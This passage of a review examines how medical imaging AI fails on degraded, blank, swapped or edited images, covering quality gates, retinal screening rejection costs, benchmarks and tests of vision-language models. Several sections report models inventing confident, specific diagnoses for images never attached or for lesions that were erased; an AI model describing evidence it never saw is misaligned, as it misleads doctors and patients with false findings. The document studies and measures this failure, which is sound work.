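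A representative of 16Bit asked at the conference how often such changes occur in practice. Samantha Santomartino, who presented the work, conceded that some were extreme but said that rotated or oversaturated images are not unusual and that milder changes also caused errors. Training can remove much of the weakness. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a new network trained on hand X-rays altered by rotation, flipping, shifting and added noise. Its average error was 5.6 months on validation images altered in the same ways. That result does not extend to kinds of damage left out of the training.

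### Benchmarks of artificial damage

To compare many models, researchers use software to damage clean images with known answers. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) applied seven kinds of damage, including motion blur, noise and pixelation, at five severities to five types of medical image, producing 175 test sets.

Their results show that a model's accuracy may drop only slightly on damaged images because it was already low on clean ones. On microscope images of blood cells, the model BioMedCLIP was right 8.6% of the time on clean images and 8.3% on damaged ones. The researchers then tuned it on a tenth of the clean training images. Their error figures imply that the tuned version was right about 80% of the time on clean images, but only about 32% on images with Gaussian noise, a fine random grain.

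Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, looked at the probabilities as well as the ranking. They took 15 pretrained encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into features, and fitted a simple classifier on top of each. The test images were skin lesions, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, with blur, compression, reduced contrast, noise or cropping at three severities. To measure calibration they sorted $N$ predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the *expected calibration error*:

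$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$, acc is the share of them that were correct, and conf is their average confidence. A bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 contributes a gap of 0.2, weighted by the bin's size.

Two of the encoders that ranked skin lesions best, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, still ranked them well on degraded images, but their calibration errors rose by 0.113 and 0.094. On retinal photographs, another encoder's calibration error rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. Across 43 pairings of encoder and dataset, the loss of ranking performance and the loss of calibration had a correlation of only 0.63, so neither reliably predicts the other. Calibration on chest X-rays was much more stable, with no rise above 0.038. The measure may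 slightly overstate this stability, because it averages over 14 findings, and rare findings with low scores leave little room for a gap between predicted and actual rates.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested 40 vision-language models, using multiple-choice questions about images with 18 kinds of damage. For each kind, three radiologists set a milder level that left the diagnostic features intact and a more severe level that made diagnosis hard but still possible. They also removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone and images in which the damage had wiped out the evidence.

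Liu and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by asking it each question ten times and measuring how consistent its answers were. Confidence is 1 if the model gives the same answer every time and 0 if it spreads its answers evenly over the options. With four options, nine matching answers and one different answer give about 0.77. The researchers report that confidence stayed high while accuracy fell, and that the gap widened as the damage to the images got worse.

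Across all 40 models, accuracy on damaged images averaged 36.6%, three percentage points lower than on clean ones, though most of the loss came at the second severity level. These averages do not support the paper's description of the loss as a "collapse". The models' overconfidence matters more than the drop, because a doctor has no cue to look again when a model is wrong on most questions and repeats the same answer.

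Another benchmark, *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0% of questions correctly on clean images but lost 36.1 points on damaged ones. The same model lost fewer than three points in Liu's test. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 3.1 points in Cui's test. The choice of images probably explains part of the difference for Gemini. Cui and colleagues set severity by a formula that measures how similar the damaged image is to the original, so some of their images may have had no readable evidence left. Their scoring also counts only correct answers, so a model that declined to read a ruined image would lose marks.

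### How a quality gate is built

A quality gate tries to stop such images before the diagnostic model reads them. Developers usually build one in four steps:

1. *Grading.* Experts label a large set of images, bad ones included, as good enough or not, and often note the fault.
2. *Scoring.* Developers fit a model, or several, to predict those labels. It gives each new image a quality score.
3. *Setting a threshold.* Images that score below it do not go on to the diagnostic model.
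4. *Asking for a retake.* The software tells the operator that the image failed, and ideally why.

The labels in the first step determine what the gate can do. They can record whether an image is good or whether a reader could rule the disease in or out from it, but only the second judgment concerns the diagnosis. The radiologists' two severity levels in Liu's benchmark come close to that judgment.

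A stricter threshold catches more unreadable images but also rejects more good ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs are unreadable. A strict threshold might catch 95 of them and also reject 90 good ones, which means 185 retakes and 5 bad images let through. A lenient one might catch 70 and reject 9 good ones, which means 79 retakes and 30 bad images let through. The right choice depends on how easily the clinic can take another picture, which is harder once the patient has gone home.

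IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, runs its diagnostic algorithm only after checking the images. The disease damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. The program is autonomous, so it gives a result without a doctor reading the images. An operator takes two photographs of each eye, and separate detectors check whether they show the right area of the retina and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. Within seconds the operator learns whether the set is good enough and, if not, whether the fault is the field of view or the image quality. After three failed attempts the software recommends drops that widen the pupil. A Spanish tool, NaIA-RD, also combines image checks with diagnosis. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* describes a before-and-after study of it in more than 42,000 patients, in which general practitioners missed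 fewer cases.

### What rejection costs in retinal screening

Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR in ten primary care offices, where existing staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. The program gave a result for 819 of 852 patients, an *imageability* of 96.1%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program based on the trial's results.

Reaching that figure took some effort. Only 64.7% of patients had a complete set of photographs at the first attempt, 23.6% needed three or more retries, and the same share needed the drops.

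The gate rejected the remaining 33 patients, and 10 of them had the disease. Excluding those 10, the program's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, was 87.4% (173 of 198). If a clinic sends everyone the gate rejects to an eye doctor, sensitivity rises to 88.0% (183 of 208). If it sends them home instead, sensitivity falls to 83.2% (173 of 208), below the trial's goal of 85%.

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used the program on inpatients with diabetes at a German hospital. They did not use eye drops, and their protocol did not allow a second attempt once the software had rejected a set of images.

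| | Trial in primary care | German diabetes hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 852 | 875 |
| Retakes after a rejection | Yes | No |
| Drops to widen the pupil | 23.6% of patients | None |
| Staff could not obtain an image | Not counted in this group | 10.5% |
| Gate rejected the images | 3.9% | 26.1% |
| Program gave a result | 96.1% | 63.4% |

The hospital's 63.4% is close to the trial's 64.7% at the first attempt. The patients differed, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the retakes and the eye drops account for much of the trial's success. The gate does not seem to have been unreasonably strict. Eye doctors who graded the same photographs could read 5.1% that the program rejected, and could not read 2.8% that it accepted.

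The gate rejected images from some groups of patients more often than others. Patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, compared with 61 for those whose images were rejected. Among patients with a clouded lens in the right eye, 61% had unreadable images. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. Older people with cataracts are therefore less likely to benefit from such a program, even if it is accurate for everyone it analyses.

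A medical student's share of rejected images also fell with practice, from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. Eye drops would have helped many of these patients, but the researchers avoided them because they can be dangerous for people at risk of a sudden blockage of fluid in the eye.

Google tried its retinal software in ordinary clinics in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of them. Their paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), describes how conditions there affected the model's performance and the nurses' work. The research took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, in partnership with the health ministry, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

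The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site. Previously, nurses sent photographs away and could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading. The software was meant to give an answer during the visit, but a rejected photograph removes that advantage. The nurse has to spend time trying again, and a patient whose pictures keep failing still needs a specialist, which may mean waiting or traveling.

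A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that such a system performed about as well as retina specialists in community screening, but warned that programmes must plan for local conditions and workflows. A commentary on it, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists more objective decisions about unreadable images as an advantage of AI. But a consistent gate helps only nurses who can act on its decision, by dimming the room or using drops.

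### Images that AI has cleaned up

Quality gates rely on bad images looking bad. Software that reconstructs or enhances scans makes bad ones harder to spot, because developers often train it to make images look smooth and sharp. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), who work at the FDA but write in their own name, warn that such software can't add information about the patient that the scanner did not record. It fills gaps with what was typical of its training images.

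They demonstrate this with a brain MRI scan to which they added an artificial lesion. MRI scanners can save time by taking fewer measurements, and software reconstructs the picture from those. With a quarter of the usual measurements, the lesion was visible in both a conventional reconstruction and an AI one, but with an eighth it disappeared from both. The conventional picture was then so poor that a radiologist would distrust it, while the AI picture looked fit for diagnosis. On a standard measure of pixel error, this AI picture scored better than the conventional picture made from a quarter of the measurements, which still showed the lesion.

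The same thing happened with real patients. Delfino and colleagues describe a CT study by Jensen and colleagues of cancer that had spread to the liver. Three readers gave AI-reconstructed scans an average quality score of 3.6 out of 5, against 3.4 for conventional ones. But they found only 136 of 161 tumours (84.5%) on the AI scans, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the conventional scans. The AI scans also used less radiation, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from that of the lower dose. It does show that scans can score higher for quality even when readers find fewer tumours on them. In another case, an AI reconstruction of a man's hip had the opposite error, showing cartilage damage that he did not have.

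A gate trained on experts' ratings of appearance would probably pass the AI-reconstructed liver scans more readily than the conventional ones. Developers could instead check the scanner's measurements before any enhancement, for example by rejecting a scan with too few of them. They could also test whether readers still find known lesions in the processed images. Reader tests require many readers and a reliable record of where the lesions are, and a good result for liver tumours may not hold for another task. Delfino and colleagues note that the FDA often clears imaging devices for general use based on laboratory tests and overall image quality, without results for each diagnosis. A hospital that runs an enhancement program before an existing diagnostic model may therefore have no evidence about how the two work together.

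## Vision-language models that answer without using the image

A vision-language model can run on the question alone, so it may describe a scan that nobody attached. It may also receive a scan and give an answer that does not depend on it. The first failure is easy to provoke and count, but the second takes more careful experiments to detect because the answer looks the same whether or not the model used the scan.

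### How the image joins the text

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. To handle pictures, developers attach an image encoder, which cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, so that image and question form a single sequence. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) reported that a chest X-ray added between 66 and 578 tokens to the prompt, depending on which of five models they used.

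A vision-language model can calculate an answer without image tokens. The remaining input is still ordinary text, which is what the language model first learned from. A question such as "What fracture is visible?" also implies that there is an image and a fracture, so the most probable continuation is the name of a fracture.

For a question $q$, an image $x$ and an answer $a$, a model that fits its training data well would respond to the question alone with an average over all the images that might have come with it:

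$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{x} P(a \mid q, x)\,P(x \mid q)$$

Suppose that 70% of the training questions about a visible wrist fracture came with an image of a broken radius, 20% with a broken scaphoid and 10% with something else. Without an image, the model gives "radius" a probability of about 0.7. Once it has written "radius", the most probable next words describe how a broken radius usually looks, so the model adds details that didn't come from an image.

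*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that training never shows the model the right response to a blank or unrelated image, so the model answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. Asadi and colleagues put more weight on what training rewards. The model is given an image and a question and has to produce a known answer. If the text is enough to predict that answer, the model can reduce its errors without learning to use the image.

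Both accounts are hypotheses. Asadi and colleagues write that they did not identify the internal mechanism, and they examined only what the models wrote. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why some models with this design do notice a missing image. Their developers may have trained them to do so or added a separate check.

### Descriptions of scans that nobody attached

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions with ten in each of 20 categories. The medical categories include chest X-rays, brain MRI, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and others cover subjects such as plants and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", as plain text with no image or further instructions.

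The test covered the leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A separate run of GPT-5 then classified each answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average across the categories, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

The mirage rate rose when the researchers added an instruction, common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is an image, and the models evidently followed that implication.

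The invented findings were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery when asked about an MRI scan. GPT-5 wrote a structured report of a normal chest when asked to interpret a chest X-ray. Two models given the same question about a tissue slide identified different tissues, kidney and heart muscle, each with textbook detail. A reader who saw only one of these answers could not tell that it was invented.

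The 60% figure is based on counting answers without hedges, not on checking for false descriptions. A safety refusal that mentioned neither the image nor any doubt would therefore count as a mirage. Such refusals are probably rare, and the published examples are plainly descriptions of pictures. With ten questions per category, the rate for any one kind of scan is a rough estimate.

The researchers had tested the models through the programming interfaces that other software uses to call them. In the chat applications, the same models detected a missing image more often, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to safeguards in the applications. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question brought the mirages back at similar rates. When an upload fails, software could easily pass on a line like that without the file.

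*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested 15 configurations of ten base models on blank images and unrelated scans. Before the extra training that the paper proposes, these configurations produced mirages in 45% to 88% of cases. The judge compared each answer with a description of the image the model had received, and the researchers checked the judge against 420 human labels, so these counts are more reliable than those from Phantom-0.

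### Why the invented diagnoses lean towards disease

To see which diagnoses a model invents, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, but never attached an image. They made 200 requests, each with a different random seed, for each of five image types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image.

"Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common individual results, but diseases together clearly outnumbered them. Many of these diseases were urgent or costly to follow up, such as heart attacks on ECGs, melanoma and other cancers.

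The prompt probably contributed by falsely stating that there was one attachment and by asking for a "final diagnosis", which encourages a model to name a disease. Published cases may also contribute, since doctors write up melanomas more often than harmless moles. On the averaging account above, a model trained on such text would invent melanomas about as often as they appear in it. The experiment covered one model, and GPT-5's normal chest report shows that an invented reading can also be reassuring.

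### How much of a benchmark score needs no image

Researchers usually measure how well a model reads scans by its accuracy on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If a model can answer many of them from the text, the score overstates its ability to read scans. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions of six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They define a *mirage score*:

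$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 61.5% of the questions in MicroVQA, a benchmark on microscope images, when given the images and 43.8% without them. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them, was therefore 71%. The models' average mirage scores across the six benchmarks were 70 to 80%, and scores tended to be highest on the medical benchmarks.

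A high mirage score is weaker evidence against a model than it appears, because guessing also produces correct answers. VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, consists of yes-or-no questions in the version used here. Random guessing would get half of them right, so a model with 75% accuracy with images would have a mirage score of 67% if it only guessed without them. MicroVQA has five options per question, so random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting that 20% from both of GPT-5.1's results leaves 23.8 points without images and 41.5 with them, a ratio of 57%.

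The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the amount that images added. Its own counts from another experiment contradict this in two cases, both involving Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, the model scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of expert-level medical questions, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

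Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, even though it had no access to the X-rays. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

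This result discredits the benchmark, because it shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without any ability to read an X-ray. It does not show that a text model can do a radiologist's work. The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions produced in the same way as the test, and it learned which answers tend to go with which wording. The radiologists presumably had no such practice and were trying to read the X-rays.

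### Blank-image results from other benchmarks

Several other studies in 2026 removed or blanked the images. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) took 286 questions with images from Poland's certification exams for medical specialists and sorted them by how much the answer depends on the image. It tested models up to GPT-5.6, which is newer than any in Asadi's study. *JMed48k* (2026) removed images from Japanese licensing exams, and *PathoJev* (2026) did the same with pathology benchmarks. *OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) replaced each image with a blank one.

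| Study | Questions | Model | With image | Removed or blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokrywka and colleagues | 140 that depend mainly on the image | GPT-5.6-sol, with reasoning | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| *JMed48k* | Radiology scans | Proprietary models, average | 77.3% | 68.1% |
| *PathoJev* | PathVQA | PathoJev-27B | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| *PathoJev* | PathVQA | PathoJev-9B | 94.6% | 62.1% |
| Baghbanzadeh and colleagues | OpenMedReason-Bench | Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 54.9% |

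The Polish result is the most surprising, because those 140 questions supposedly cannot be answered from the text, and chance is 20%. One published example from the exam suggests how a model might answer without the image. The question shows a CT scan of a head injury and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, and the fifth describes bleeding from veins beneath that membrane. A candidate who knows the two conditions can pick the odd one out without looking at the scan. GPT-5.6-sol also answered 42.9% of text-only exam questions correctly when given only the five options, without the question.

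The two PathoJev models have nearly the same accuracy with images, but without them the larger model loses 9 points and the smaller one loses 33. Accuracy without images therefore depends on the model as well as on the questions. A larger language model can infer more answers from the same clues in the text.

Models can also score high without images when most questions have the same correct answer. In *ModaLens* (2026), the correct answer was Yes for 2,707 of 3,199 chest X-ray questions. Given only the question, the tested model scored 84.6%, the same as if it had always answered Yes. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on Yes cases and on No cases, was 50%, which is chance level. When the model also received the image, its plain accuracy fell to 77.3% and its balanced accuracy did not improve.

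Not every benchmark can be answered from the text alone. When *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) replaced the images in GMAI-MMBench, another medical benchmark, with black ones, accuracy stayed close to the chance level of 23.8%. Training can also make a model depend more on the image. *MedLVR* (2026) describes a model trained with marked image regions. On VQA-RAD, blanking the image lowered its score by 33.9 points, compared with 27.1 for a model trained on the same data without that method.

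Baghbanzadeh and colleagues also scored the models' reasoning against a checklist of the observations, medical facts and inferences that a good explanation should contain. With blank images, accuracy fell by about a quarter for all five models they tested, but the reasoning scores fell by 30 to 51%. Scores for general medical knowledge fell least, and scores for descriptions of the image fell much more. Asadi and colleagues had found no noticeable difference between explanations written with and without images. The two results are consistent if invented explanations read well but contain the wrong details. Someone with the correct explanation can catch the errors, but a patient or doctor using the model normally doesn't have one.

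### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 30 academic subjects, scores were higher without the instruction to guess in 23 subjects, higher with it in 5, and tied in 2.

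The researchers conclude that the model works in two different ways. They suggest that when it answers as if it had an image, it uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when it treats its answer as a guess. As evidence, they report that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which would be expected if its training had included similar questions.

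A simpler explanation is possible, because the guessing prompt also asked the model to write out its reason for the choice, and this request may have affected the result. The comparison also covered only one model. Whatever the explanation, a designer who asks for guesses will underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image. Pokrywka and colleagues followed the advice not to ask for guesses and did not tell their models that anything was missing.

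### A filter that also removes lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose repairing existing benchmarks with a filter called B-Clean. All the models being compared first answer every question without images, and the filter removes any question that at least one model gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. The researchers applied the filter to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and it removed about three quarters of the questions in each.

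The three-quarters figure combines the questions that any of the three models got right without the image. The best single model got 49.6%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports the combined figure as "at least one frontier model" having answered three quarters of the questions, which no single model did.

Lucky guesses account for many of the questions that the filter removes. Suppose that every question in a benchmark requires the image, and three models guess independently among five options. The probability that all three are wrong is $0.8^3$, or 0.512. The filter would remove the other 48.8% of the questions because at least one model guessed correctly, even though the questions aren't flawed. With four options, it would remove $1 - 0.75^3$, or 57.8%.

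| Benchmark | Right without images: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Removed by the filter | Removed if all three guessed at random | Removed if their successes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (1,042 questions) | 43.8%, 44.9%, 32.1% | 77.0% | 48.8% | 79.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (2,000) | 43.9%, 49.2%, 37.9% | 74.3% | 48.8% | 82.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (1,730) | 47.9%, 49.6%, 44.6% | 75.3% | 57.8% | 85.5% |

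The last column uses the models' actual success rates but assumes that the models succeed on each question independently of one another. If a benchmark were a mixture of giveaways and sound questions, the models would tend to succeed on the same ones, and the filter would remove far fewer questions than predicted. For MicroVQA, it removed almost exactly the predicted share, which suggests that most MicroVQA questions contain weak clues that let a model rule out an option or two before guessing. The models' successes overlap more on the other two benchmarks, which therefore probably contain more real giveaways.

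The filter also distorts scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the roughly 20% expected from fresh random guesses. The filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so the model is wrong again whenever it repeats its earlier answer. The 15.4% is better understood as the share of these questions that the model answered correctly only once it had the image.

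Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered scores are meaningful only for comparing the models that took part. But the number of questions removed is still a poor measure of a benchmark's faults. A better filter would give each model the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and remove the question only if some model answered correctly at least four times. A random guesser would do this on 0.7% of five-option questions, so three random guessers would remove about 2%.

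### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A model that could answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares $M(x, q)$, the model's response to a question $q$ with image $x$, to $M(\emptyset, q)$, its response without an image. If both answers are "pneumonia", the model may have ignored the image, or it may have used an image that showed pneumonia. The answers alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the paper treats the comparison only as a proxy for whether the model used the image.

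Changing the image while keeping the question gives better evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether pneumonia is present. Five systems were vision-language models, and two more received only the question. The eighth, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, and it received only the image. The main tests used the 1,852 questions about the presence of a finding.

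In the *same-label swap*, the researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's that had the same correct answer. In the *opposite-label swap*, the new X-ray had the opposite answer. They then looked at the questions that a system had answered correctly for the original X-ray and calculated three rates:

- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the share of those answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
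- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the share that change after the opposite-label swap.
- The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), which shows how much more often answers change when they should than when they should not.

Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly. After the same-label swap it keeps eight of its answers, so the UAR is 80. After the opposite-label swap it changes five, so the OFR is 50. The SSP is the OFR minus the 20% of answers that changed after the same-label swap, or 30. A perfect reader would score 100 on all three. A model that always answers Yes has a UAR of 100 and an OFR of 0, so its SSP is 0. A model that answers by coin toss scores about 50 on both, so its SSP is also about 0.

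| System | What it receives | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
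| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, gave only Yes answers about the original X-rays. Mistral changed some of its answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. The other three vision-language models used the image. All the systems fell into the same groups on X-rays from a second hospital.

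Those three models still kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. RAD-DINO kept about 40% without receiving the question, so the question's wording can't explain its failure to change those answers. A model that uses every image but interprets it poorly will also fail to change its answer. The small gap between RAD-DINO and Gemma-4 suggests that poor image interpretation explains more of the failure than reliance on text does.

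Plain accuracy would have hidden these differences. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, more than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) or Mistral (46.6%). On 452 questions whose answer was always Yes, it scored 91.8%. On the questions that depend on the X-ray, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, and Gemma-4, the best vision-language model, scored 10.4 points higher on the questions both answered. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

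The researchers also blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as containing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the image. A black rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed 3% to 10%. The test is imprecise, because signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box. Blacking out the marked area changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of another's.

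A model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer, did not show which answers depended on the marked area. Qwen3-VL assigned an average probability of 82.3% to correct answers that changed when the area was hidden and 93.5% to those that did not. The other systems that used the image showed the same pattern. Trusting only high-probability answers would therefore favour answers that did not depend on the area.

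All five vision-language models in this study have freely downloadable weights, and they received the X-rays at a low resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. The results may not hold for commercial models or higher-resolution images, though the swap test would work on both.

### Noise, a cat and no image at all

Lotfinia and colleagues then replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, or removed the image altogether. Gemma-4 performed best. With no image, it declined all 1,852 questions about findings. It declined 840 when given the noise and 1,599 when given the cat, usually with the explanation that "there is no chest". It answered No to all the questions it didn't decline.

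When Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered questions about the noise and cat images, they also always said No. In a hospital, those answers would look like the results for a healthy chest. LLaVA-Med kept all its correct Yes answers. RAD-DINO, which cannot decline to answer, said Yes to 76.6% of the questions with the noise image and 84.0% with the cat image.

Those two percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers used one noise image and one cat photograph throughout. Each question asks, in fixed wording, about one of 13 findings or about any acute abnormality, so RAD-DINO produced only 14 separate verdicts on each picture. The percentages therefore depend on how many questions concerned each finding, and a different noise image could give a very different result. Gemma-4's refusals have the same limitation, since its response to one cat photograph is weak evidence of how it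 responds to photographs in general.

Removing the image had a different effect from replacing it. Qwen3-VL never answered Yes when shown the noise or the cat, but with no image it answered Yes to 30.5% of the questions, compared with 8.1% for MedGemma-1.5-4B. A test with blank or meaningless pictures may therefore miss what a model does after a failed upload, and a test with no image may miss how it responds to such pictures.

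The replacements also show why accuracy without a proper image is hard to interpret. If a model answers No to every question, its accuracy is the share of questions whose correct answer is No. Two models that ignore a noise image can therefore get very different scores if one defaults to Yes and the other to No.

### Newer models and erased lesions

The most recent test covers nine commercial models, including three from the GPT-6 family, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) asked each model yes-or-no questions about colonoscopy images, X-rays, ultrasound, MRI and CT. For 183 cases, they replaced the image with a uniform grey one. All nine models requested a better picture, and none claimed to see the finding.

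That is a great improvement on the mirage rates of a year earlier, but the tests differed in ways that favour the newer models. The newer models were told they could ask for a better image, which was not an option in Phantom-0. They were also given an empty image, whereas Phantom-0 used only a question. The study does not show what the same models do in a chat when an upload fails.

The main experiment tested whether the models used an image that was present. The researchers took 219 images with a lesion that experts had outlined, and used software to fill the outlined area with texture resembling its surroundings. They call the result an *erased* image. A model might respond to traces of the editing and not to the missing lesion, so they also made a *control edit*, which filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure compares how often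 a model denies the finding, or declines to decide, on the two kinds of image:

$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

The *evidence sensitivity gap* (ESG) is the share of erased lesions that a model reports as absent, minus the share it reports as absent when the lesion is still there. A model that does this for 60 of 100 erased lesions and 15 of 100 remaining ones has an ESG of 0.45. The ESG is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, and also for one that reports a lesion as absent whenever it detects an edit.

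The nine models were right on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions, but they also reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the lesions that had been erased. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a gap of 0.470. The researchers tried prompt warnings, worked examples, more reasoning and higher resolution on three models, and none of these solved the problem. All nine models gave perfect results on blank images, so a hospital that tested them that way would not have detected this failure.

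Some of the erased lesions were probably still visible. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist looked at 36 of the images with erased lesions, without knowing which images had been edited, and reported the erased finding on 16. On the 20 they judged free of it, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time. With only 20 images, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 56%.

The wording of the question also mattered. In colonoscopy, the models reported 26.9% of erased polyps when asked about a polyp and 52.4% when asked about any abnormality. The first figure is fairer, because a Yes to the broader question may be correct if the image shows something else wrong. The models also reported findings on 9.0% to 30.9% of unedited images that had no lesion, which shows that part of the problem is a general tendency to report disease.

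Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was right on 84.9% of the images with lesions. But it did no better than the model they had started from on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp in view. A second version, also trained on unedited frames, did much better on such pairs from a hospital that had supplied none of its training images, with a gap of 0.612. Training on artificial erasures alone was evidently not enough for the model to recognize a healthy bowel.

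## Checking that the right kind of image has arrived

Input-validity checks test whether an image is the right kind, such as a chest film, before the diagnostic model runs. Quality gates look for faults such as blur and are designed on the assumption that the image is the right kind. The validity checks that need the least computation use only the file and its header. Others examine the pixels, run a second trained model, or are part of the measurement itself.

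### The file and its header

Software can start by opening the file, which usually fails if a transfer broke off partway. For a CT or MRI series, it can then check for missing slices. Each slice's header gives its position along the body in millimetres. If the positions run 0, 2, 4, 8, the slice at 6 is missing. Slices missing from one end of the series leave no gap, so the software must compare the length covered with the length expected.

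The expected length can be misleading. Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, points out that a header summary may describe the planned scan, or date from before some slices went missing, and so list full coverage for an incomplete series. The positions of the slices that arrived are more reliable evidence of coverage.

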